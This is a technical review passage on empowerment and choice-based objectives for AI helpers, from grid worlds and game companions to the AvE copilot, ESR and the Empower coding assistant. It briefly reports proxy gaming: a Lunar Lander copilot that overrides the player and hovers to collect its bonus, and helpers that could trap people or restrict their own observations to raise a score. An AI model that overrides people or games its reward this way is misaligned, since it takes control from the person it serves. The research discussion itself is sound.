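The grid experiments did use longer horizons, but their estimate of choice assumes a motionless helper, which has no action entropy to subtract.

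An *ablation*, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, could have filled this gap. Franzmeyer and colleagues report only one, on joint learning, where the recipient and the helper learn at the same time instead of one after the other. It bears on whether the method needs a recipient with fixed habits, which is a reasonable concern about helping people, but it doesn't change or remove the entropy terms.

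A direct test would give the helper room to wander and train it separately on two rewards, the entropy of the full state and the same entropy given the helper's actions. In the earlier example with a door and a separate room, the first reward favours wandering and the second favours holding the switch, so even a simple grid should show the difference. The estimate would have to let the helper move during the horizon, or the two rewards would again be identical.

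### Later use of the choice measures

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use discrete and entropic choice again in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in grid worlds they built to study assistance with more than one person present. They point out that Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers could affect the recipient only by moving. In the new grids, some helpers push or pull boxes, and others have no body and can move any box. The recipient and a bystander are both simulated, and each earns a reward for reaching a goal that the helper does not know.

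Yang and colleagues trained helpers on four objectives: the two choice measures, an estimate of empowerment, and the variance-based proxy from AvE. In a sample run, all four increased the recipient's influence or choice, while the bystander's fell. This extends the earlier results to helpers that can rearrange the environment. But it is weaker evidence of help than the apple and capture results, because the choice-based helpers were rewarded for increasing the recipient's choice.

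Yang and colleagues also compute the measures differently from the originals. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate choice from the recipient's actual behavior, but Yang and colleagues' helper does not know the recipient's policy, so they simulate a recipient that picks every action with equal probability. This keeps entropic choice from scoring a recipient low for heading straight to an apple. It does not prevent the blocked corridor, because the calculation above counted only the cells within reach, and a recipient that moves at random can reach just as few.

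The new version of entropic choice is not conditioned on the helper's actions, so these experiments do not test the subtraction either. Yang and colleagues also note that the choice measures assume that only the recipient's own actions influence which states will be available to it. Conditioning on the helper's actions would remove the helper's randomness from the score, but a bystander who sometimes stands in the recipient's way could still make the recipient's future position less predictable, which would count as extra choice.

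The altruistic agents that Shah and colleagues study compute another agent's empowerment and pick the action that raises it most. They do not learn a policy from rewards, so the results are not direct evidence about the choice measures. The missing comparison would take little compute, since training the recipient, the bystander and the helper on one of Yang and colleagues' layouts with one objective takes 55 seconds on a single graphics card.

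## What is empowerment, and how can one agent raise another's?

The choice measures depend on what the recipient usually does, so a recipient that heads straight for an apple can appear to have few options. Empowerment instead measures what an agent could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose goal for a single animal or robot. They argue that sugar matters to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each lets its owner do more.

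Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions, and the state n steps later comes out. The *capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Empowerment in state s is the capacity of this channel:

Emp_n(s) = max I(A_1,…,A_n; S_n|s),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the action sequence. Empowerment is zero if every sequence has the same result, or if the results are random whatever the agent does. One bit is the control of an agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes.

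In the original definition, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so only results the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their brain fire. A neurosurgeon might notice the firing, but this ability adds nothing to the person's empowerment if the person never perceives the effect.

The formula becomes much simpler when every action sequence has exactly one result. With no transition noise, the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state, which is highest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in the survey *Empowerment*. In the four-cell corridor, with a horizon of two steps and moves that always succeed, the recipient's empowerment is 2 bits with the door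 open and 1 bit with it shut. With the door open, it stays at 2 bits even if the recipient always goes for the apple.

### The probing distribution

The action probabilities in the formula form the *probing distribution*. Du and colleagues stress that it serves only to calculate empowerment and never to choose the agent's actions. An agent that maximises its own empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next, then moves to the state where it is highest.

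Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent may prefer a spot at the top because the option to jump is available there. But it does not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. If its footing is unreliable, it also keeps a little further from the edge.

The calculation requires the probability of each result *if* the agent takes a given action, which can differ from how often an observer sees that result follow the action. Suppose a person carries an umbrella only when rain is forecast. An observer who doesn't know the forecast will see that the streets are wet more often when the person carries an umbrella, but carrying it gives the person no control over the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by what happens when someone intervenes to set the action.

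Estimating another agent's empowerment is a serious practical problem for a helper. Franzmeyer and colleagues object that it requires knowing the other agent's possible actions and having access to a simulator of the environment, whereas their choice measures need only observation.

### Calculating empowerment for a door that sticks

Suppose the recipient stands at a door that sticks. Pushing gets the recipient through half the time, and waiting always leaves it on the near side. Because pushing is unreliable, counting reachable states no longer gives the recipient's empowerment. The standard way to compute it is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972.

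The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for the actions. For each action it calculates

d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂(p(s'|a)/p(s')),

where p(s') is the overall probability of result s' under the current action probabilities. The value d(a) is large if the action's results differ greatly from the average results. The algorithm then multiplies each action's probability by 2^d(a) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

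In the first round, the recipient ends up on the near side with probability ¾ and on the far side with probability ¼. For waiting, d is log₂(1 ÷ ¾), or 0.415. For pushing, it is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 0.208. Multiplying each action's probability, 0.5, by 2^d gives 0.667 for waiting and 0.577 for pushing. Rescaling these gives probabilities of 0.536 and 0.464, which are used in the next round.

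| Round | Probability of waiting | Probability of pushing | d for waiting | d for pushing | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The mutual information is the average of the d values, weighted by the action probabilities. In the limit the two d values are equal, so another round changes nothing. The recipient's empowerment is then 0.322 bits. Waiting ends up more probable than pushing because its result is certain. A helper that repaired the door so that pushing always worked would raise the recipient's empowerment to 1 bit.

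For longer horizons, the algorithm treats every action sequence as a separate action. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences of length ten, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the method soon becomes infeasible. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) still uses the method for small channels, but first removes sequences that exceed the agent's starting budget. This makes sense for human recipients, since an open shop adds little to the options of someone with no money. Larger problems require sampling or learned estimates.

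The calculation usually assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which can understate its control. Suppose one of two doors unlocks at random after the recipient sets off. A recipient that must choose a door beforehand gets through half the time, so its empowerment over which side it ends up on is 0.322 bits, as with the sticking door. If it can see which door is unlocked before choosing, it can always get through, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most settings, but Salge and Polani later argued that it matters when agents respond to each other.

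### Potential and realised control

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information under the policy the agent follows, with no maximisation. It therefore measures the control the agent exerts, while empowerment measures the control it could exert. The sticking door example shows how both differ from entropic choice.

| Recipient's policy | Door | Entropic choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
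|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes half the time | Sticks | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Pushes half the time | Works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always pushes | Sticks | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always pushes | Works | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the recipient that always pushes, repairing the door lowers entropic choice from 1 bit to 0, because the recipient now reliably gets where it is going. Effective empowerment is zero either way, since the recipient never varies its action. Of the three measures, only empowerment gives the helper a reason to repair the door.

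Franzmeyer and colleagues work out when the two measures agree. If the probing distribution equals the recipient's policy, the mutual information is entropic choice minus the transition noise. If transitions are also deterministic, the noise is zero and the two are equal, as in the rows where the door works. They call this mutual information empowerment, but it is effective empowerment, because the probing distribution is fixed and so there is no maximisation. It equals empowerment in the original sense only if the recipient's policy achieves the maximum, as it does when the recipient pushes a working door half the time.

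### A companion that protects a player

The most direct way to turn empowerment into help is to reward the helper for the recipient's empowerment alone. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), add two more terms. An NPC, or non-player character, is a game character that software controls. Here it is the helper, and the player is the recipient. Under *coupled empowerment maximisation*, the helper chooses the action that maximises

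0.5 E[Emp(recipient)] + 0.3 E[Emp(helper→recipient)] + 0.2 E[Emp(helper)].

The E outside each term averages over what might happen next. The middle term is the capacity of the channel from the helper's actions to what the player perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues include it to keep the helper where it can affect the player, while the helper's own empowerment keeps it alive and able to act. They found the weights by trial and error.

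They tested the method in a simple dungeon game in which characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. Enemies chase or shoot the nearest opponent. The helper looked two actions ahead when calculating empowerment.

When an enemy was about to kill the player, the helper shot the enemy. It did so for any positive weight on the player's empowerment, even if the enemy was no threat to the helper. But at first it intervened only if the player's death lay within its horizon. A wounded character in this game can do everything a healthy one can, so a nonfatal injury doesn't immediately affect empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made the helper's model assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines. The helper then protected the player from injury as well as death.

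Another test had two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. A helper that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of a room, because it has few moves in a corridor. When its influence over the player was given a weight of at least 0.3, the helper followed the player through. It also tended to stand diagonally next to the player, where it was close but not in the way.

However, the helper sometimes fled from the player because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the helper. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule that ignores player actions likely to reduce the helper's empowerment to zero. They think such a rule is necessary for supportive behaviour, but that a longer horizon could replace the adjustment for health.

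In the last test, enemies threatened both characters. If the player could survive a hit, the helper first saved itself, then killed the player's attacker, and finally dealt with its own attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the helper sacrificed itself.

These results show that a few general terms can produce varied and recognisable help. But they come from scenarios the researchers designed, without human players. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that the weights might not suit another game. The trust rule and the adjustment for health also depend on the designer knowing that the player is friendly and that injuries matter.

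The player's empowerment in a given state is the same whatever the player wants, so the player's goals affect the helper only through where the player goes. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore go too far when they also say that including the player's empowerment guides the helper by the player's goals.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' conditional objective subtracts the helper's actual influence on the player, measured as mutual information, whereas coupled empowerment adds the helper's potential influence, measured as capacity. A bodyguard who stays within reach of the player can affect the player without pushing them around, so the two objectives conflict less than their opposite signs suggest. Still, a helper could raise the capacity term by putting itself in a position to trap the player, and only the term for the player's own empowerment counts against doing so.

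### Three kinds of empowerment for Asimov's three laws

Salge and Polani avoid rewarding the helper's influence over the recipient by reversing the direction of that channel. Their proposal starts from the three laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. These require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argue that robots cannot reliably apply such rules because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to people. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead:

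| Aim | Quantity | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the human | Human empowerment | From the human's actions to what the human perceives |
| Compliance | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the human's actions to what the robot perceives |
| Self-preservation | Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to what the robot perceives |

In a simulation that illustrates human empowerment, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. If the person is close enough to get past the beam within the horizon, their empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because they can then walk past. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to them, because it is in their way.

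In a second simulation, the robot switches off inside a zone around the person. Its own empowerment is zero there, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep its distance. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is highest around the edge of the zone, where the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it, so the person gains control over the robot's position in the same places where the robot loses it. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction because rewarding the opposite direction could lead a robot to take control away from the person.

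A robot can also raise this transfer term by responding consistently to what the person does. When the simulated robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view. Any consistent response would raise the term, even one the person didn't want. Salge and Polani expect people to learn which gestures produce which responses, but they acknowledge that this is far from obeying spoken orders.

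Combining the three quantities is difficult. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested a strict ranking as an alternative to weights, with the player's empowerment first. Salge and Polani object that human empowerment nearly always differs at least slightly between actions, so the other terms would almost never affect the choice. A robot using this ranking would let every robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. Weights avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them. Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would make the extra terms unnecessary, since a person with no working robots has fewer options later. They do not test this, and empowerment is hardest to calculate over long horizons.

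A short horizon also limits how well human empowerment can protect people. A robot using it might stop someone from falling into a pit, but might not accept a small restriction now that prevents serious damage years later, as environmental laws do. The designer also has to specify what the person perceives. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot protects their mobility but ignores, for example, whether they can see.

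### Potential influence between agents' actions

Transfer empowerment can also end at another agent's next action instead of its sensors. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, use this version to train agents that cooperate on a shared task. Agents that train together may come to rely on each other's habits instead of responding to what their partner does, and then fail when the partner changes. To encourage agent j to respond to agent k, they add to the task reward

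T(k→j) = max I(A_k; A'_j|s),

where A_k is agent k's action and A'_j is agent j's next action. The maximum is over hypothetical policies for agent k only. Agent j follows its actual policy, so training it to respond more reliably raises the value.

This resembles the *social influence* reward that Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2019. Van der Heiden and colleagues describe that reward as the mutual information between the agents' actual actions. Mutual information is a reduction in uncertainty, so it cannot exceed the smaller of the two action entropies. An agent that has settled on one good action therefore has no social influence by this measure, even if its partner is watching closely.

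Suppose a speaker can signal "left" or "right", and a listener always goes the way the speaker indicates. The target is on the left, and the speaker signals "left" 95% of the time. The mutual information is only 0.29 bits, and the speaker could raise it to 1 bit by giving the wrong signal half the time. Transfer empowerment is already 1 bit, because the listener would respond if the signal changed. In their later paper, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (2022), van der Heiden and colleagues likewise argue that social influence may need scaling back once the agents have found a good strategy, while transfer empowerment does not conflict with acting predictably.

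In one task from the 2020 experiments, a speaker guides a listener to one of several landmarks. The harder version has more landmarks than symbols, so the speaker cannot simply name the target, and it has obstacles that only the speaker can see. In another task, three agents must spread out over three landmarks. The table gives success rates for each reward and for MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together.

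| Task | MADDPG | Social influence | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one of 3 landmarks, with 3 symbols | 92.0% | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Reach one of 6 landmarks, with 5 symbols and obstacles | 40.5% | 31.5% | 61.1% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks | 80.5% | 61.9% | 89.9% |

Transfer empowerment made little difference in the easy task but helped considerably in the harder ones. In the three-agent task, van der Heiden and colleagues also tried *joint empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from all the agents' combined actions to the next state. It did better still, with a success rate of 95.9%, and it takes less computation for large groups because it does not treat every pair of agents separately.

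These agents all had a task reward, so the results are weaker evidence about goal-free help. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that transfer empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward to select useful ones. A listener that always went the opposite way from the signal would also score 1 bit.

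## How well does maximising a person's empowerment work in tests?

Exact empowerment is far too slow to calculate for a helper that has to learn while a person is using it. Researchers testing the idea on people, or in games with many possible states, have therefore used substitutes that are faster to compute. The AvE method uses the spread of the places that random actions lead to. ESR uses effective empowerment, which neural networks can estimate from recorded behaviour. Empower, a method for coding assistants, uses the predictability of what a programmer will type next. Each did better than most of the alternatives its developers tried, but they reward quite different things, so success for one is only weak evidence for the others.

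### AvE and the spread of random futures

AvE stands for "assistance via empowerment". Du and colleagues give the helper the reward

R = R_original + c × Emp(recipient),

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much the recipient's empowerment counts. In small grids they estimate empowerment by running 1,000 random trajectories from the current state and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous environment nearly every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different, so a count would be meaningless. There they use the variance of the end states, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

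Variance is quick to compute, but it can rank states differently from empowerment. Suppose every move succeeds. In one state the recipient can reach two places 10 metres apart, and in another it can reach four places in a row, spaced 1 metre apart. If the places are equally likely, the first state has a variance of 25 square metres and an empowerment of 1 bit, and the second has a variance of 1.25 square metres and an empowerment of 2 bits. A helper rewarded for variance would prefer the first state. Like state entropy, variance includes movement that the recipient does not control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is low and similar everywhere. They compared it with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both measures were highest with the pendulum upright.

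The first test was a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person who heads greedily for a goal. The helper can move the blocks and see where the person is, but it can't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared AvE with a helper that infers the goal from a list of candidates, and they varied the list. They ran 100 trials with random goals. The step counts in the table exclude failed trials.

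| Helper | Success, person in corner | Mean steps | Success, person in centre | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| AvE, counting end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
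| AvE, variance of end states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference was as reliable as AvE and faster when it had a short, correct list of goals. When every cell was a candidate goal and the person was in the centre, goal inference failed half the time, while AvE always succeeded. AvE took about twice as many steps, but the comparison is a little unfair because AvE's average includes the goals on which goal inference failed.

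The goal-inference helper failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited in the next cell, which gave the helper no new information, and the two stayed there until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. A real person would probably try something else, and a helper with a better model of people would treat the waiting as evidence. The 50% is therefore partly a result of pairing this helper with this simulated person. Du and colleagues point out that a stuck helper could switch to increasing the person's empowerment, which would lead it to move the block off the goal, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

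Goal inference has also developed since 2020. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) considers only goals that are plausible in the current situation, infers which one the person has, and blends its help with the person's own inputs, which can override it. Considering only plausible goals avoids the long candidate list that caused trouble in the grid, though the shorter list can still omit the true goal.

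### The copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues then tested AvE with people in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot shared the controls with the player. It received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaced an input only if it estimated that another action was better by some margin.

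The copilot did not know where to land, but its reward depended on landing in the right place. The experiment therefore compares a task reward alone with a task reward plus an empowerment bonus, and does not test help without a task reward. The bonus was the variance in the craft's final position over ten random trajectories. This measures how manoeuvrable the craft is, whether the player or the copilot is steering, so it measures the player's control only indirectly.

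The researchers chose the bonus weight, 0.001, using simulated pilots with various defects. A pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone. It succeeded in 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that received the bonus. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

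Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The copilots continued to learn during the games, and the researchers varied which one came first. The players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. Nobody played without a copilot, so the study shows the value of the bonus but not of the copilot as a whole.

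The players' reports were less clear. On a seven-point scale, they rated the copilot with the bonus 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, against 5.55 for the copilot without it. They also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft slower and steadier and left them less control of the side thrusters. This is a mixed result for a method meant to increase a person's control, because the copilot made the craft easier to fly partly by taking over some of the flying.

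When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, preventing any landing, because a craft can move in many directions only while it is in the air. Suppose that landing earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and that each step in the air earns a bonus of c. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth c ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100c, which is more than landing immediately is worth whenever c is above 0.01. The actual game penalises running out of time, which raises this threshold but does not remove it.

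A copilot that maximised exact empowerment instead of the variance proxy could hover too, because exact empowerment is also lower on the ground than in the air. Reaching the goal leaves the recipient with fewer options, which is also why the helper kept its recipient out of a corridor with an apple at the end. In Lunar Lander, the task reward prevented this problem as long as the bonus was small. But the researchers found the right weight for the bonus by counting successful landings, which they could do only because they knew that players wanted to land.

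### ESR and control under the recipient's actual behaviour

Random trajectories include many things the recipient would never do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the recipient's actual behaviour instead. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations or ESR, trains the helper to maximise effective empowerment in the form

E[Σ γ^t I(A_t; S⁺|s_t)],

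where A_t is the recipient's action at time t and S⁺ is a later state. The number of steps between them is random. Nearby states are more likely than distant ones, and with γ = 0.9 the average gap is about ten steps. The sum makes the helper value the recipient's control later as well as now.

Calculating this directly would require the probability of every later state, which is impractical if a state is an image. ESR instead estimates a ratio of probabilities by having neural networks solve a matching problem. The helper and the recipient act together, and the program records the current state s, both agents' actions, and a later state g. It then shuffles the later states within a batch of these records. One network has to match each later state to the situation it came from, given s and both agents' actions. A second network has to do the same without seeing the recipient's action. If the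 first network is better at it, the recipient's action must have affected what happened.

Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and a third network does the same for the later state. The score for a possible match is the inner product of the two lists, meaning that the program multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Training raises the scores of true matches relative to false ones. This is *contrastive learning*, and at the end of successful training the scores are, up to a constant,

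score 1 = log₂(P(g|s, a_helper, a_recipient) / P(g)),

score 2 = log₂(P(g|s, a_helper) / P(g)).

P(g) is how common the later state is across all the records. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels it:

score 1 − score 2 = log₂(P(g|s, a_helper, a_recipient) / P(g|s, a_helper)).

The average of this difference over the recipient's actions and the later states is the mutual information between them, given the helper's action. ESR uses the difference as the helper's reward and trains the helper with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

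Suppose the recipient stands at a door and pushes it half the time. The helper left the door unlocked in half of the records, so the recipient ends up on the far side in a quarter of them. When the door is unlocked and the recipient pushes, it always gets through. The first score is then log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 and the second is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1, so the helper's reward is the difference, 1 bit. When the door is locked, the recipient stays on the near side whatever it does, so both scores are log₂(1 ÷ ¾), or 0.415, and the reward is zero. Because unlocking the door earns more reward, the helper learns to do it without anyone telling it what the door is for.

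If the recipient always pushed, the reward would be zero in both cases, as effective empowerment was for the sticking door. ESR therefore depends on the helper being uncertain about what the recipient will do. This uncertainty can exist even when every recipient is completely decisive. If half the people who come to the door want to go through and half want to stay, the helper cannot predict what the next one will do. Myers and colleagues use such a spread of possible goals to prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward people can expect.

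Both networks take the helper's action as input. The definition of effective empowerment does not require this, so Myers and colleagues also trained a version without it. That version learned less well, especially in harder grids, which they attribute to the matching problem being noisier without the helper's action. Franzmeyer and colleagues also condition on the helper's actions, but they do so to stop the helper from earning rewards for its own randomness. The experiment by Myers and colleagues does not show whether conditioning has that effect.

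### ESR in grids and kitchens

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on the block-moving grid from the AvE experiments and on versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With the original two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with similar results, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. The two goal-inference methods also failed in all but the easiest version. A version of ESR that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than the standard one, presumably because clearing a path can take several moves, and the early ones may not increase the recipient's control.

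The harder test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The recipient was a program that imitates recorded human players, and the helper's input was an image of the kitchen. The table gives the average score in three kitchen layouts. "Reward inference" estimates the recipient's reward from its behaviour.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
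| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. The random helper beat or nearly matched the other two methods everywhere, so it is the more demanding comparison. ESR scored 21%, 40% and 32% higher than the random helper, which are solid gains but much smaller than its 18-fold advantage over AvE in the Cramped Room. AvE's very low score there suggests that it was getting in the way. The table doesn't include a helper trained directly on the game's score, which would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

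In the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the partner's lead, because adding to that pot made the partner's choice matter more. A helper that aimed only to finish dishes might have filled the other pot first. The example shows how ESR can respond to what a recipient is doing without representing the recipient's goal, which a measure based on random trajectories cannot do.

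All the recipients in these experiments were programs. Myers and colleagues list other limitations that would matter with people. The helper has to observe the person's actions, which is easy in a game but not in a kitchen, and learn by trial and error alongside them. The method also assumes both agents see the same state, and a helper that could restrict its own observations might raise its estimated reward without helping anyone.

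### How Empower decides where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to coding assistants, which are language models that suggest how to continue a program. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The recipient is the programmer, whose action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the state is the program so far. The assistant can suggest anything from one token to an entire program, so it has to decide where to stop.

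The argument starts from an upper limit on mutual information:

I(A; S⁺|s) ≤ H(A|s).

The entropy of the next token is an upper limit on how much information that token can give about the finished program. If everyone would type a colon at this point, typing it gives the programmer no control over the result. The assistant may as well type it for them and stop when they next have a real decision to make.

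To estimate this predictability, Ellis and colleagues use an ordinary language model, the *estimator*. They take an existing program, cut it at some point, and let the estimator assign a probability to each token that follows. They add up the tokens' surprise, log₂(1/p), and keep the longest continuation whose total is below a threshold η. Because surprises add where probabilities multiply, this is the longest continuation with a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop, up to "for i in range(":

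| Next token | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Total surprise (bits) | Probability of the continuation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| ) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| : | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| First token of the loop's contents | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.22 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.20 | 0.05 |

With η = 0.32 (a probability of 80%), the continuation stops after the colon and the programmer decides what the loop does. With η = 4 (about 6%), the continuation also includes the first token of the loop body.

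The assistant is trained on these shortened continuations, and learns from them what to suggest and how much, without anyone having to rate its suggestions. The estimator is not given the problem the program is meant to solve, so it counts a token as predictable only if it can be predicted from the code so far.

AvE and ESR reward the helper for putting the recipient in a state where its actions have more effect. Empower instead looks for places where the programmer's next action would have little effect, and completes them itself. It doesn't measure that effect directly, but uses entropy as an upper limit on it. A predictable token can't give the programmer much control, but an unpredictable one may not either. For example, if a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "result", the choice has an entropy of 1 bit but no effect on what the program does. Empower still leaves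 this choice to the programmer, which is fairly harmless because it only means typing a few more characters.

The estimate is also rough, because it uses the surprise of the one token the programmer typed instead of the average over all the tokens they might have typed. If one option has a probability of 95% and the other 5%, the average, which is the entropy, is 0.29 bits, but the method assigns 0.07 bits if the programmer typed the common option and 4.3 bits if they typed the rare one. Ellis and colleagues accept the approximation because it is simple and works in practice.

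### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model acting as the programmer. At each turn, this model accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. The researchers mainly compared Empower with assistants fine-tuned on the next 10 or 20 tokens of the same programs, regardless of how predictable those tokens were. They report that Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline.

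The table gives the percentage of 554 competitive programming problems solved, with two models as the programmer. All Empower results use η = 0.32.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
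| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

Empower comes first in every row, which is good evidence that the stopping rule helps in this setting. The closest match to the 192% figure is a single row, in which success rises from 9.7% to 28.2%, an increase of 191%. Averaged over the three assistants, the increase over the same baseline is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* as published at ICML, a machine learning conference, no longer includes the 192% figure.

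The size of Empower's advantage also depends on the baseline. With Llama as the programmer, fine-tuning on 20 tokens made every assistant worse. In the row with the largest gain, Empower beat the assistant without fine-tuning by 66%. No comparison includes a programmer working alone, so part of Empower's advantage could come from interfering less.

The experiments provide some evidence that Empower does well for reasons other than just the shortness of its suggestions. In the Llama–Llama pairing, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an assistant without fine-tuning that was limited to ten tokens, compared with 32% from Empower, but solved only 15.6% of the problems with the ten-token assistant. A high acceptance rate therefore does not mean that an assistant is helping.

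The simulated programmers were also unusually predictable for these assistants, because the assistants were trained on solutions written by the same model that later simulated the programmer. Ordinary coding assistants rarely have thousands of examples of the code their user would write.

### Real programmers

Eighteen people then tried Empower on one of two short Python problems. They worked for 25 minutes without an assistant and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, both using Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was not fine-tuned and was limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set the threshold to η = 4, so this version of Empower had learned from much less predictable continuations than the one in the simulations.

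| | Empower | Assistant without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

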